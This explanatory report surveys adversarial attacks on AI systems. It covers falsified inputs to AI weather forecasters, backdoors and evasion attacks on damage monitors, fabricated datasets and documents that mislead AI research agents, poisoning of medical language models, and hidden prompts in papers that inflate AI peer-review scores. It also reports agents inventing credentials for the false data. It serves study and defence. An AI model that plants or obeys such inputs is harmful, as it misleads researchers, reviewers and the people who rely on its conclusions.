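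The changes may also fade in a physics-based model. In the real atmosphere, wind, pressure and temperature constrain each other, and a physics-based model quickly damps many changes that break this balance. Ueyama and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it. The size of the effects in the original study also suggests that they come partly from GenCast itself. A change in the starting state of 7% of the usual error seems very unlikely to warm a city by 24.6 °C in two days in the real atmosphere.

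Given the evidence on typhoon tracks, the Katrina result seems more likely to carry over to a physics-based model than the disappearing rain does. A more careful attacker might also do better. For research on weather control, Ueyama and colleagues developed a method that guides GenCast's refinement passes instead of altering the grid directly. It removed up to 85% of the rain in the target area with smaller changes than the original attack used, and some of the rain moved to neighbouring areas, as one would expect. They have not tested those changes in a physics-based model either.

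### Attacks on other AI forecasters

In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked FourCastNet, an AI model that had tolerated random noise in its starting state. They altered the starting state so that the 24-hour forecast would resemble conditions expected five days ahead. They report that the change was 57% as large as the random noise when they altered near-surface temperature worldwide, and 11% as large when they altered a region over South America.

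Those percentages compare a change to one field with noise added to all 20. For each value altered, the worldwide change was about 2.5 times as large as the noise, and the regional change was about twice as large. The comparison therefore doesn't show that FourCastNet fails under changes smaller than noise it can tolerate. The regional attack also failed to reproduce the intended temperature pattern. The team suggests that this happened because the model mixes information from neighbouring areas, which dilutes a local change.

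*Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the program that finds cyclone tracks in a finished forecast. The researchers trained a network to imitate this program, then used the network's gradients to alter GraphCast's forecast until the program drew a track of their choosing. Their method produced the chosen tracks more often than conventional attacks did, and with fewer false storms. The main attack changes the forecast, so it requires access to the forecasting system's output. The researchers also used the altered forecasts to train a model that produces false inputs, which is closer to the GenCast scenario.

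Attackers have interfered with weather data. Deng and colleagues cite a 2014 intrusion at NOAA that disrupted satellite data. They also cite a French investigation into suspected tampering with temperature sensors at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris, where unusual spikes had coincided with profitable bets on the weather. They do not report an attempt to steer an AI forecast in either case.

### Safeguards in daily forecasting

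Imgrund and colleagues argue that weather services should delay large-scale deployment of AI models unless they can fully trust their data sources. But ECMWF had begun operational forecasts with its AI model, AIFS Single, on 25 February 2025, before the study appeared in April. It was the first international centre to do so with a global AI model. NOAA launched its own suite of AI models on 17 December 2025, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). An upgrade to NOAA's main AI model took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026). Both centres use their own AI models rather than GenCast, and nobody has shown that the attack works on those models.

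NOAA's suite includes an ensemble of 31 AI forecasts and a hybrid ensemble that combines these with 31 physics-based ones. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that the hybrid is more accurate than either set alone on most measures. The hybrid may also help forecasters detect attacks. If false data produced a hurricane only in the AI forecasts, a forecaster could see that the two sets disagreed and look for the cause.

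An ensemble made only of AI forecasts offers less protection. GenCast starts all its forecasts from the same states, so a false grid affects all of them, and the attack succeeded against the median of five forecasts. Physics-based ensembles vary the starting state, but usually around an estimate based on the same observations.

Imgrund and colleagues don't think that running physics-based models alongside AI models is an adequate long-term defence. If a weather service ran a physics-based model only when the AI model forecast extreme weather, it wouldn't check a forecast from which an attacker had removed a storm. This objection is weaker for ECMWF and NOAA, which routinely run both kinds of model. The researchers' stronger objection is that a disagreement between models doesn't show which forecast is false, because models often disagree without any attack, and AI models sometimes predict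 extreme events earlier and more accurately than physics-based ones.

Weather services also issue new forecasts several times a day. If an attacker altered only one grid, the next forecast would probably move back towards the truth, and the jump might attract attention. The attacker would have to keep the deception going until people had acted on it. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty but point out that the repeated updates could also help the attacker, because each assimilated state influences the next and small changes could build up over time.

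Human forecasters are a further safeguard, since NOAA presents its AI models as guidance for them. A forecaster would surely question a temperature of 5 °C during a heat wave, but a hurricane track shifted along the coast would look much more ordinary. The National Weather Service has also published accuracy checks for its AI models since June 2026, according to its notice *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification* (2026). These checks can reveal that a model is getting worse, but a single falsified forecast would hardly affect an average over many forecasts.

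On this evidence, keeping physics-based models running and testing them on altered grids seems more useful than delaying AI forecasts. Because AI models need so little computing, a weather service might retire its physics-based models and lose its best independent comparison. Imgrund and colleagues expect another defence, adversarial training of a global model, to be too expensive or to make the model less accurate. Using only fully trusted data would mean discarding useful observations.

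Newer models that skip assimilation may make the attack easier. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) cites several, including GraphDOP and AIFS-DOP. An attacker with white-box access to such a model could compute a gradient for each satellite reading without having to work out how assimilation would transform it. The attacker would still have to get the false readings past quality control and guess what all the other instruments would report.

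## Damage monitors that report a damaged structure as sound

A false result from a damage monitor can go unnoticed for much longer than a wrong weather forecast. If a monitor misses a crack in a bridge, the crack can grow until an inspector sees it or something fails. Engineers install these monitors because damage is hard to measure directly, so an operator often has nothing at hand to check a "sound" result against.

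### From a vibration to a label

In a laboratory, a shaker usually replaces traffic and wind as the source of vibration. *Active Digital Twins via Active Inference* (2025) describes a system for a railway bridge that takes a recording each time a train crosses. A program reduces each recording to features, numbers that tend to change when the structure is damaged.

The simplest feature is a natural frequency. For a weight on a spring it is

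f = (1/2π) √(k/m)

where k is the stiffness and m is the mass. If a bridge that vibrates at 3.00 Hz behaves like this and loses 10% of its stiffness, the frequency drops to 2.85 Hz. But 11% more mass has the same effect, so a queue of lorries can look like damage. *Disentangling Damage from Operational Variability* (2026) describes this as a central challenge for the field, because traffic, wind and temperature can alter a structure's properties as much as damage does, or more.

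A frequency response function gives more detail, showing how strongly a point on the structure responds to a given input at each frequency. Its curve has peaks at the natural frequencies, and damage can shift the peaks or distort the curve between them.

A model then turns the features into a label. In the railway system, a classifier scores each type of damage, and another model estimates the severity only if the classifier detects damage in some part of the bridge. If the classifier wrongly labels a damaged bridge as sound, the analysis therefore stops before severity is estimated.

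A monitor gives a false negative when it labels a damaged structure sound, and a false positive when it labels a sound structure damaged. *On the vulnerability of data-driven structural health monitoring models to adversarial attack* (Champneys, Green and colleagues, 2021) considers the consequences of each error. A false negative can let damage worsen until the structure fails, while a false positive leads to an unnecessary inspection or repair. Inspection also tends to reveal a false positive. Repeated false alarms, however, reduce trust in the monitor, so an attacker might hide damage indirectly by causing so many that the operator ignores a real alarm.

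### The Los Alamos frame

Champneys and colleagues at the University of Sheffield and Los Alamos National Laboratory attacked a classifier for a three-storey laboratory frame. Many researchers test their damage detectors on data from this frame. A shaker drives its base with random forces between 20 and 150 Hz, and sensors record the acceleration of the base and of each storey. The data contain 100 recordings of 12.8 seconds for each of 17 states of the frame.

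| Number of states | Condition of the frame | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | Undamaged |
| 2 | 1.2 kg added to the base or first floor | Undamaged |
| 6 | One or two columns with 87.5% less stiffness | Undamaged |
| 5 | Bumper, with a gap of 0.05 to 0.20 mm | Damaged |
| 3 | Bumper and an added 1.2 kg | Damaged |

When the upper storeys sway far enough, the bumper hits a hanging column and makes the response irregular, as a crack does when it opens and closes. A smaller gap between bumper and column represents worse damage. The softened columns represent the effects of weather and changing loads, which a good monitor should ignore. "Damaged" therefore means that the bumper is in place, and even a large loss of stiffness, which many bridge monitors are designed to detect, counts as normal variation.

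The classifier feeds the frequency responses of the base and the three storeys, 1,640 numbers in total, through a small network with 16 hidden units. On 500 examples kept out of training, it identified the right state 98.6% of the time. It raised two false alarms and missed no damage. In the other five errors, it mistook one gap for another of similar width.

To attack it, Champneys and colleagues trained a second network that rewrites the 1,640 numbers before the classifier receives them. This network first learned to return its input unchanged. Training then continued with a loss of the form

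loss = (distance from the false label) + λ × (average squared change to the input)

with λ set to 1. The false label was "normal" for every damaged example and the most severe damage for every undamaged one. Once trained, the network needs no new search for each recording, unlike the attacks on the heat exchanger, so it could falsify readings continuously as they arrive.

In the test, the transformation made the classifier label all the undamaged examples as damaged and all but one of the roughly 240 damaged examples (99.58%) as undamaged. This is slightly short of the abstract's claim that it turns every example into an adversarial one. The "one transformation" is much more elaborate than one fixed pattern added to every reading. It has about 656,000 weights, some 25 times as many as the classifier, and computes a different change for each input.

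Champneys and colleagues set no limit on how much the attack could change the frequency-response curves, and judged by eye whether the altered curves still looked like the originals. Curves altered to cause a false alarm were almost indistinguishable from the originals. Curves altered to hide damage had noticeably different scatter, so an engineer who looked at them would have a better chance of catching this more dangerous error. The experiment altered the frequency responses directly, whereas someone who tampered with the sensors would have to produce vibration signals that turn into those altered responses after averaging and scaling.

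A black-box version of the attack worked less well. Champneys and colleagues compressed each example into ten numbers and used differential evolution to find a way to alter them. The attack caused the intended error in almost every case, but the altered curves looked more like the false class than the true one. An engineer would probably have agreed with the classifier's wrong label or noticed that the data had changed suddenly. When they optimised examples one at a time and picked the best, they found some that might fool an engineer.

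That search also had to score about 100,000 candidate transformations, each on a set of examples, because it made ten runs of 100 rounds with 100 candidates per round. Champneys and colleagues cite the argument that an operator can stop attacks that need thousands of queries by limiting how many can be made.

### Three routes of access

Champneys and colleagues sort the possible routes into a monitor by what the attacker reaches:

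- **Sensing.** An attacker on site can add an impostor sensor, feed a false signal to a real one, or eavesdrop on its readings.
- **Storage.** A break-in, physical or digital, can expose the training data and the stored model, which an attacker can use to prepare adversarial examples.
- **Implementation.** An insider, or someone who deceives one, can learn the model's design and parameters.

Champneys and colleagues consider white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows how the model works, more realistic for structural health monitoring than black-box attacks. NIST's taxonomy calls the assumptions behind white-box attacks very strong, but both views can be right if the attacker is an insider or the developer has published the model. Public authorities may want suppliers to disclose how their monitors work, to help them reject poor ones, but Champneys and colleagues point out that this openness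 makes white-box attacks easier.

An insider with full access could overwrite the label, so altering the input is more useful to an attacker who can reach only the sensor data or who expects someone to rerun the model on the stored readings.

Whether an engineer could notice the change depends partly on the structure. Champneys and colleagues think a person is unlikely to recognise damage from the measured signals alone, which is why they looked at frequency responses. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing robustness of data-driven SHM models*, agree about the Los Alamos frame, where the raw signals of a damaged and an undamaged state look alike. But they also tested a scale model of a bridge, and say professionals can tell its four states apart directly from the acceleration curves. An engineer who looked at those curves could see that they contradicted a false "sound" label.

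### Training a monitor to resist

Yang and colleagues used a 1:20 model of a real three-span bridge, fitted with 18 accelerometers. They towed a 0.3 kg car across the deck in 15 seconds each time, first with the bridge undamaged and then at three stages of cracking. Their network labelled 99.51% of the data correctly, but that figure includes the 70% of samples they trained it on.

Each sample contains only 20 readings per sensor, taken at 8,192 readings a second. If these readings are consecutive, a sample lasts 2.4 milliseconds, too short to contain one cycle of a 100 Hz vibration. In that case, the network must rely on something other than the full vibration, such as the pattern of movement across the sensors at one moment. A monitor that analysed longer recordings might be more or less vulnerable to attack.

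Random noise with an average size of 0.003, on the scale of the data, lowered the accuracy to 94.03%. An attack with the same limit, using repeated gradient steps, lowered it to 26.75%, close to the accuracy of guessing among four states. Yang and colleagues kept the adversarial changes 25 to 50 decibels below the signal, or about 0.3% to 6% of its typical size. They consider noise of this size normal in such monitors, so an operator might not find the changes suspicious.

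The defence combines adversarial training with circle loss, an extra term in the training objective. The ordinary loss only measures whether the final label is right. Circle loss also compares the network's internal numbers for different examples, and it is lower when these numbers are similar for examples of the same structural state and dissimilar for examples of different states. An attacker then has to change an example more before its label changes. The training set mixes examples from three attacks, since a model trained against one attack often remains weak against another.

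The table gives the percentage of samples labelled correctly. The limits on the change, 0.003 for the bridge and 0.1 for the frame, are on different scales. "Adversarial training" is a standard version without circle loss. Carlini and Wagner designed the optimised attack to find very small effective changes.

| Structure and attack | Undefended | Adversarial training | With circle loss |
|---|---|---|---|
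| Bridge, no attack | 99.5 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| Bridge, one gradient step | 38.1 | 86.9 | 87.0 |
| Bridge, repeated steps | 26.8 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| Bridge, optimised attack | 1.2 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| Frame, no attack | 99.6 | 98.5 | 95.9 |
| Frame, one gradient step | 13.8 | 70.8 | 77.2 |
| Frame, repeated steps | 6.5 | 69.5 | 76.5 |
| Frame, optimised attack | 0.0 | 25.2 | 55.5 |

Circle loss helps a good deal on the frame, but nearly all the improvement on the bridge comes from adversarial training. When Yang and colleagues removed circle loss but kept the same mixture of attacks, accuracy under repeated steps fell only from 81.1% to 78.3%. The optimised attack still leaves the defended bridge model no better than a guess. The protection also weakens as the attacker's limit grows, and with a limit of 0.005 instead of 0.003, the defended bridge model was right 57% of the time.

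The defence also raises the bridge model's error rate without an attack from about 0.5% to 3%. If a monitor checked a sound bridge once an hour and every error raised an alarm, there would be about five false alarms a week instead of one. An operator could wait for several "damaged" labels in a row before acting, which would filter out scattered mistakes but do little against an attacker who falsified every reading.

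In noisy conditions, however, the defended model can be more accurate. With random noise of size 0.005, it labelled 97.3% of the bridge samples correctly, compared with 80.5% for the undefended model. An owner who doubts that anyone would attack the bridge might still want this kind of training.

These accuracy figures do not show how often an attack hides damage. If the network classifies two cracks as two larger cracks, the label is wrong but the alarm still goes off. Yang and colleagues show a case where the most damaged bridge state passes as undamaged, but a count of such cases would be a better measure of safety than overall accuracy. Champneys and colleagues reported their count separately.

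Attacks prepared on a substitute model were weaker than white-box attacks, which use the real model. Under substitute-model attacks with repeated gradient steps, the undefended bridge model was still right 75% of the time and the undefended frame model 45% of the time. An outsider without the real model would therefore have much less control over the bridge monitor than a white-box result suggests.

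### One false variable

*One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense* (Zhuo, Shardt and Ge, 2022) describes an attack that alters only one of a classifier's input variables. The experiments run it on the Tennessee–Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant, and on a dataset of steel-plate faults. The attack succeeded nearly as often on the chemical plant as the strongest gradient attack of its type, which alters every variable, and more often than that attack on the steel plates.

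The attack changes only one variable but may change it by a large amount, so it is not necessarily subtler. Zhuo and colleagues also chose the variable so that the altered sample would not stand out to an operator viewing a simplified plot of the data. The consistency checks that Roy and colleagues suggested for the heat exchanger might still expose the false reading. Zhuo and colleagues instead trained the classifiers on altered samples, and report that this made them more resistant to the attack and more accurate.

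Machine-health models, which judge the condition of equipment from sensor readings over time, have the same weakness. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of PHM algorithms*, an early study of these models, demonstrated successful attacks on two real-world applications.

### An object that hides a defect

Researchers at CEA-List, a French research institute, built a backdoor into a monitor that uses a different technique from vibration monitoring. Its sensors, placed around a metal plate, send their own waves through it. According to UPC, the Polytechnic University of Catalonia, a defect reflects or disturbs part of the wave, and the sensors pick up the difference. A program can combine their signals into an image of the plate. *Defect sizing using convolution neural network applied to guided wave imaging* had already shown how a network trained on simulated images can estimate the size of a defect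 in an aluminium plate.

CEA-List's network estimates the position and radius of a defect. The slides for *Deceiving Defect Detection*, a talk at a machine-learning security workshop in Paris in September 2025, give the fullest account of the attack. The researchers wanted the network to estimate a radius below 1 mm, the threshold under which an operator would not intervene, whenever a trigger object lay on the plate. They trained it on ordinary images labelled with the correct radius and on images that included the trigger, labelled with a radius of zero.

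A digital trigger is a pattern pasted into the image, while a physical trigger is an object placed on the plate. The physical trigger is harder to use because the object also disturbs the waves and changes how the defect appears. The poisoned examples therefore gave the network conflicting information about the defect's position. To avoid this, the researchers ignored position errors on those examples and trained only the predicted radius towards zero.

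The results changed between the talk and the institute's later announcement, CEA-List's *SHM*:

| Trigger | September 2025 talk | Later announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | 85.7% to 98.2% | Over 90% |
| Physical | 51.8% | Over 80% |

The announcement says the team had consolidated its results and intended to submit a paper, but it does not explain the improvement. The talk suggests two possible reasons. The team planned to balance the training on clean and poisoned examples better, and it had found that the object's position matters a great deal. The attack worked when the object and the defect were both far enough from the ring of sensors, and failed when one masked the other. If the later trials used better positions, the 80% figure applies to an attacker who knows roughly where the defect is.

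Even without the backdoor, the network's estimate of the radius was off by 1.51 mm on average, more than the 1 mm threshold. A defect with a radius of 2 mm could therefore pass as harmless through ordinary error. Comparing how often the same defects pass with the backdoored network and with a clean one would isolate the backdoor's effect.

CEA-List describes the poisoned model's behaviour on normal data as nominal. According to the slides, its average radius error on that data was as high as 2.06 mm, about a third more than the clean model's, which is described there as a slight degradation. An operator who knew the clean model's error might notice the increase in an acceptance test.

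The attacker needs extensive control of the training. The slides list equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples, with 1,810 simulated and 272 measured examples of each kind, and the researchers also changed the loss function. A supplier or an insider could do this, but not someone who only slipped a few false files into a shared dataset. Other attacks need less control. *Poisoning object detection models for surface defect inspection* (2026) reports that, for a detector of defects in steel surfaces, false labels in less than 12% of the training data could lead to serious misjudgements of a defect's size and importance. Altering the images had little effect, even when the attacker changed more than half of those in a class. That attack corrupts the detector generally, so a standard accuracy test is more likely to reveal it than to reveal a backdoor.

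CEA-List calls its work the first experimental demonstration of its kind worldwide, but whether that is true depends on how narrowly "its kind" is defined. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) had already used everyday objects as triggers against face recognition. Huo, Schmies and colleagues (2025) used lighting, which varies naturally during welding, as the trigger against a weld-crack detector, and succeeded in over 90% of cases on their test set. The CEA-List experiment may still be the first in which an object on the structure disturbs the waves the monitor measures.

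A trigger can also be an ordinary-looking sensor reading. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) studies a model that several parties, one of them malicious, train together without sharing their data. The trigger is an unusually low value from one temperature sensor at the end of a recording. It made the model report "not faulty" 94.9% of the time on average, while the error on ordinary data rose only from 16.59 to 16.86. According to the paper, a cold reading already suggests a healthy engine, so the poisoned training only strengthens a response that looks legitimate. Some of the 94.9% may therefore be due to the false reading alone, which would also tend to mislead an unpoisoned model.

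*Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) includes attacks that make a monitor report a fault but name the wrong component. An inspector who finds that component sound might well conclude that the alarm was false.

The CEA-List researchers adapted a defence called Neural Cleanse, a program that searches a model for hidden triggers. With it they could detect a digital trigger fairly easily, but only under strong assumptions, and they report no such success with the physical trigger. In the face-recognition study, Neural Cleanse and three other defences all performed worse than expected on physical triggers, mainly because they rely on the assumption that a model processes poisoned and clean inputs differently internally.

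### How far a laboratory result carries to a bridge

The frame's shaker and the plate's sensors deliver a controlled input, but nobody knows exactly what forces a day's traffic applies to a bridge in service. Readings from a real bridge therefore vary more, which makes a small false shift easier to hide. But the same variation could undo a perturbation that the attacker had calculated for particular conditions. It also makes the classifier less reliable even without an attack, so one should not expect 98.6% accuracy on a bridge.

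The laboratory classifiers also learned from many examples of damage. Such data are scarce for real bridges because owners don't damage them to collect it, and Champneys and colleagues name this shortage as one reason why few large structures had these systems when they wrote. A practical monitor may learn only the undamaged bridge's normal readings and flag departures from them. The experiments on the frame, the scale bridge and the plate did not attack a monitor of this type. Moving a damaged reading into a broad range of normal ones could be harder or easier than moving it across the boundary between two learned states.

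An attacker who controlled all the sensor feeds could also send data that no model could detect as false, such as readings from before the damage occurred. A more robust classifier would not help against this input falsification, because adversarial training protects against attackers who can make only small changes.

On most bridges, monitoring supplements inspection. A false "sound" label removes an early warning, but an inspector may still see the crack if it is visible and the next visit comes in time. The laboratory results make it plausible that someone with the right access could suppress the warning. They don't include an estimate of how often a bridge would fail as a result, which depends on how fast the damage grows and how soon the next inspection takes place.

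The risk increases if an owner relies on the monitor to postpone inspections or to decide which bridges to inspect first, because a false label then also delays the inspection that might have exposed the error. It can also leave some communities with less inspection than others. This risk may matter sooner for machines than for bridges. Champneys and colleagues list monitoring systems already in use on US Navy equipment and military helicopters, where an operator may use sensor readings to decide whether a part needs attention before its next use.

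## False data and text given to AI research assistants

Unlike a damage monitor, which reads only the sensors its owner has installed, a research agent picks its own sources, often from sites where anyone can post. An attacker can therefore mislead the agent without access to it, the user's computer or any instrument.

### From a question to a conclusion

*FORGE* (Pan, Zhang et al., 2026) describes how an agent writes a long report. The agent starts with a quick search and uses the results to split the user's question into smaller ones. For each smaller question, it searches again, ranks the documents by how closely their wording and meaning match the question, and summarises the top few. The summaries can lead to further rounds of questions before the agent combines everything into a report. An agent that analyses data finds its datasets in much the same way.

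Take the hydrologist who asks whether a river's spring floods come earlier than they did in 1980. Suppose they don't, but the agent finds a fabricated table of 40 yearly flood dates that move earlier by 0.3 days a year. If the dates scatter around that line by about 8 days, the standard error of the trend is

8 / √[40 × (40² − 1) / 12] ≈ 0.11 days per year

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.52. The interval excludes zero, so the agent reports that the floods now come about 12 days earlier. The analysis is correct, but the conclusion is false. The confidence interval allows for chance variation in dates that somebody really recorded. It doesn't allow for the possibility that nobody recorded them, and more invented rows would only make it narrower.

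### A warning from 2021

Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester, two researchers in the Netherlands, described attacks of this kind in 2021, when language models could barely imitate a scientific abstract. Their paper *Epistemic defenses against scientific and empirical adversarial AI attacks* defines such an attack as deliberately and maliciously crafting AI-generated samples to distort knowledge in science or engineering. It calls these attacks "not yet prevalent but technically feasible" and works through one case in which attackers use AI-generated data to mislead security engineers and another in which they use AI-generated text to manipulate scientific writing.

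*Immoral programming* (Aliman and Kester, 2022) describes earlier work in which researchers used the language model GPT-2 to write false reports of cyber threats. Security experts accepted most of the reports as true, and the reports could also corrupt the training of automated defences. In a small user study, peer reviews written by GPT-2 misled experienced reviewers.

Aliman and Kester propose mostly philosophical defences. They want scientists to judge a claim by how well it explains the world compared with its rivals, and to give less weight to the amount of data behind it. They also want scientists to judge a claim's content separately from its source, because AI text generators and the detectors built to catch their output will keep improving in response to each other. Their remaining principle, an adversarial one, is that researchers should state bold theories and try hard to refute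 them, and should practise on AI-generated texts. One concrete proposal is the registered report, in which reviewers assess a study's design before the results exist.

Later experiments have tested the attacks far more thoroughly than these defences. Judging content separately from its source seems particularly hard to do with data. A table of flood dates, for example, contains no explanation to criticise, and its value depends on whether somebody measured the river.

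### Honest researchers, false datasets

*Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) reports the largest test so far of fabricated data on research agents. The attacker alters a public dataset and posts the new version, with a misleading description, on a site such as GitHub or Kaggle. The researcher using the agent is honest, nobody has tampered with the agent's language model, and the dataset contains no hidden instructions. The attacker cannot see the researcher's question. To keep the test fair, one of the three authors made the false data and another wrote the questions, which never mentioned a dataset.

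The questions covered five topics:

- discrimination in hiring
- immigration and fertility rates in Europe
- police stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia
- the safety of autonomous vehicles compared with human drivers in California
- the effect of using generative AI on people's motivation for later tasks

For each topic, the team made two false datasets that supported opposite conclusions, and used one at a time. They wrote each question in three ways, from a single neutral sentence to a long request for critical analysis. They tested OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, and Google's Gemini CLI running Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran every combination five times, for a total of 450 runs.

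| Grade | What happened | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No success | The agent did not find or use the false data, recognised the manipulation, or produced no false results | 183 | 40.7% |
| Partial success | False results appeared, but the agent raised a caveat or noticed an apparent error | 44 | 9.8% |
| Full success | False results appeared without either | 223 | 49.6% |

Gyevnár and colleagues describe full success as a false conclusion without caveats, but their scoring rule also counts runs in which only the statistics were false. Runs ended in a false conclusion 61% of the time with the neutral question and 27% of the time with the critical one.

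The direction of the lie made no measurable difference. Counting partial successes, attacks that exaggerated the original finding succeeded 58% of the time and attacks that contradicted it 60%. The agents differed more:

| Agent | Full success | Runs in which the agent flagged the data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 62.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code | 55.3% | 4.7% |
| Codex | 31.3% | 11.3% |

Full success was least common on autonomous vehicles (36%) and most common on motivation (69%). Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that the wording of the questions explains part of this difference, since the more detailed questions on vehicles included a caveat that the available accident records are hard to compare. Motivation after using AI is also a new research question, so the models may have had few established findings to check the false data against.

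Most of the drop in false conclusions with the critical question must have come from agents leaving the false dataset out after downloading it. The team attributes much of the agents' resistance to their failure to find the dataset, but agents downloaded it in 91% of runs with the neutral question and 77% with the critical one. If only the download rate had changed, the critical question would still have led to false conclusions in about 52% of runs instead of 27%. Agents sometimes left the dataset out because it had not been peer reviewed, but more often because it did not suit the method that the question called for. Checking for suitability would not exclude a false dataset that suited the method.

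### Caveats without suspicion

Agents flagged a problem with the false data in only 27 of the 450 runs. They attributed it to an error in method or reporting in 23 of these, and recognised deliberate manipulation in the other four. The critical question did not reliably improve detection.

The caveats that agents raised without prompting were usually the kind found in any careful paper, such as that the data could not establish a cause or that a trend was not statistically significant. Some agents given the fertility dataset noticed that its description made causal claims with no basis, but they discussed the difference between correlation and causation instead of asking why somebody had made those claims. An agent that raises this kind of caveat is still treating the numbers as real measurements, and the caveat may even make its report look more trustworthy.

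Some agents also claimed credentials that the false data did not have. One wrote that the dataset came from a pre-registered study, meaning one whose plan was published in advance. Another wrote that a peer-reviewed paper cited the false dataset, when the paper cited only the original. In other runs, the false dataset's description contained planted criticisms of the genuine dataset's methods, which led agents to question those methods. Finding more sources did not help in those runs, because the agents used the false source to discount the true one.

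The models seem able to spot manipulation when told what to look for. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) reports tests in which agents received a corrupted knowledge graph, a database of facts and the links between them. When a follow-up prompt named the exact attack method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised it in all 30 trials. A prompt that asked for criticism without naming the method was "operationally useless", so a researcher would have to suspect the particular attack already to write a prompt that works.

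General scepticism was more useful against the false datasets. When Gyevnár and colleagues told agents to act as rigorous, critical scientists, the attack still fully succeeded in 17% of runs, and the agents used the false data in 81%. A structured audit of the data's origin and contents reduced full successes to zero.

### How far these numbers carry

The team kept its false datasets in private repositories so that they would not mislead anyone. To let the agents find them, it supplied a search tool covering four data platforms and told the agents to use it before searching the wider internet. This may have made the datasets easier to find than in ordinary use. In a spot check without this instruction, agents still looked for datasets, but the check could not test whether they would have found a false one on the open web. Gyevnár and colleagues say the attack has not yet been observed outside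 their experiments.

The study also shows more clearly that agents adopt fabricated evidence than how far their conclusions were from the truth. The genuine hiring data end in 2021 and the genuine traffic-stop data end in 2018, but the conclusions drawn from fabricated data concern later years. Those conclusions are unfounded, but the genuine data cannot disprove them. The vehicle records are so hard to compare that even the conclusion drawn from the original records is weak.

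All five topics are social or partly social, and people disagree about most of them. The team points out that a model may have firmer prior knowledge in physics or medicine, which would make false data easier for the model to notice. But false data in those fields could be harder for a user to recognise, since understanding the fields takes expertise.

### False documents in a long report

Attackers can also fabricate text for an agent to retrieve. Pan and colleagues added false documents to the search results of gpt-researcher, an open-source agent, which ran on OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. The documents had to outrank genuine web pages to reach the agent's summaries. With five false documents for each of 25 questions, an average of 26.4% of the claims in the final reports matched claims in those documents. This percentage is weighted so that a claim that frames the whole topic counts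 twice as much as a single checkable fact.

Reports that forecast trends were the most affected (35.1%) and reports that compared methods the least (14.2%), perhaps because a comparison gives the agent a fixed structure to fill in. When the agent did more rounds of research with three false documents, the overall share stayed between 13% and 16%, but the false material moved from the framing of the topic into statements of fact, which readers are less likely to recognise as opinion.

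The score probably overstates the harm somewhat, because it also counts matches with uncontroversial statements in the false documents. The claim that false documents spread by changing the agent's plan has better support. When Pan and colleagues reminded the agent of the user's original question each time it planned a new round, the score on ten questions fell from 38.5% to 18.3%.

### Corrupted training text

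An attacker can corrupt the text that a language model learns from, so that the model's parameters encode a false claim. The claim can then appear in any answer on the subject, even if the agent never finds it in a source. An early example is the fake cyber threat reports that Aliman and Kester discuss, which were aimed at automated defences.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted false medical information in The Pile, a popular training dataset, and trained models on the result. Replacing just 0.001% of the training tokens (the word fragments a model reads) made the models more likely to repeat medical errors. The corrupted models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so an ordinary accuracy test would give little warning, as with CEA-List's backdoor.

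In a training set of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, or roughly the length of ten novels. That can be a large share of the text on one subject. If genuine text about a certain drug made up 0.002% of the training set and an attacker added half as much false text, a third of the training text about the drug would be false. Alber and colleagues report in their supplementary material that terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most frequent medical terms in The Pile, and the names of specific medications are among the rarest. An attacker may therefore need less text to mislead a model about an obscure drug than about high blood pressure.

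Most medical terms in The Pile come from PubMed's papers and abstracts, where planting text is harder than on an ordinary website. The experiment placed the false text directly in the training set, so it measures only the effect of text that an attacker has already got in. In a real attack, a developer's filters might remove some of the text before training.

Someone with access to a trained model can insert false facts without tampering with its training text. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how researchers did this with biomedical facts by altering 1.1% of a model's weights. They confirmed the effect on 1,025 false facts, while the model's performance on other biomedical tasks stayed about the same. The risk is mainly to people who download a model from an unfamiliar source.

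Both studies tested the models' answers, not research agents built on the models. An agent might correct a false claim the model has learned by reading good sources. It might also accept a false dataset more readily because the data agree with what the model has already learned. Gyevnár and colleagues assumed an untampered model, so their success rates do not cover false data given to a tampered one.

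### Instructions hidden in papers

In prompt injection, the attacker gives the model instructions instead of false evidence, which the other two routes rely on. It is also the one route that people have already used in science. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) discusses real manuscripts that contained instructions for AI reviewers, written so that human readers could not see them. The paper warns that hidden prompts could also bias literature summaries, but most measurements so far concern review scores.

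*When Reject Turns into Accept* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of these studies. It tested 15 kinds of hidden text on 13 language models, using real conference submissions and templates with no scientific content. The eight open models reviewed 200 documents, and the five proprietary models reviewed a subset of 50. Each model scored each document out of 35 with and without the hidden text, and the team compared the two scores.

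Attacks changed up to 86.26% of the open models' decisions. In the worst case, Mistral Small's scores rose by an average of 13.95 points, enough to move a paper from 13, a weak reject, to 27, an accept. Size did not explain the differences between models. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, was nearly as vulnerable as Mistral Small, while the scores of Qwen 3, with 30 billion, never rose by more than 2.3 points on average. Most attacks barely changed GPT-5's scores, but GPT-5 Mini, its smaller version, was less resistant. Some attacks lowered scores instead, as when hidden text claimed that other people approved of the paper and Falcon 3's score fell by about four points.

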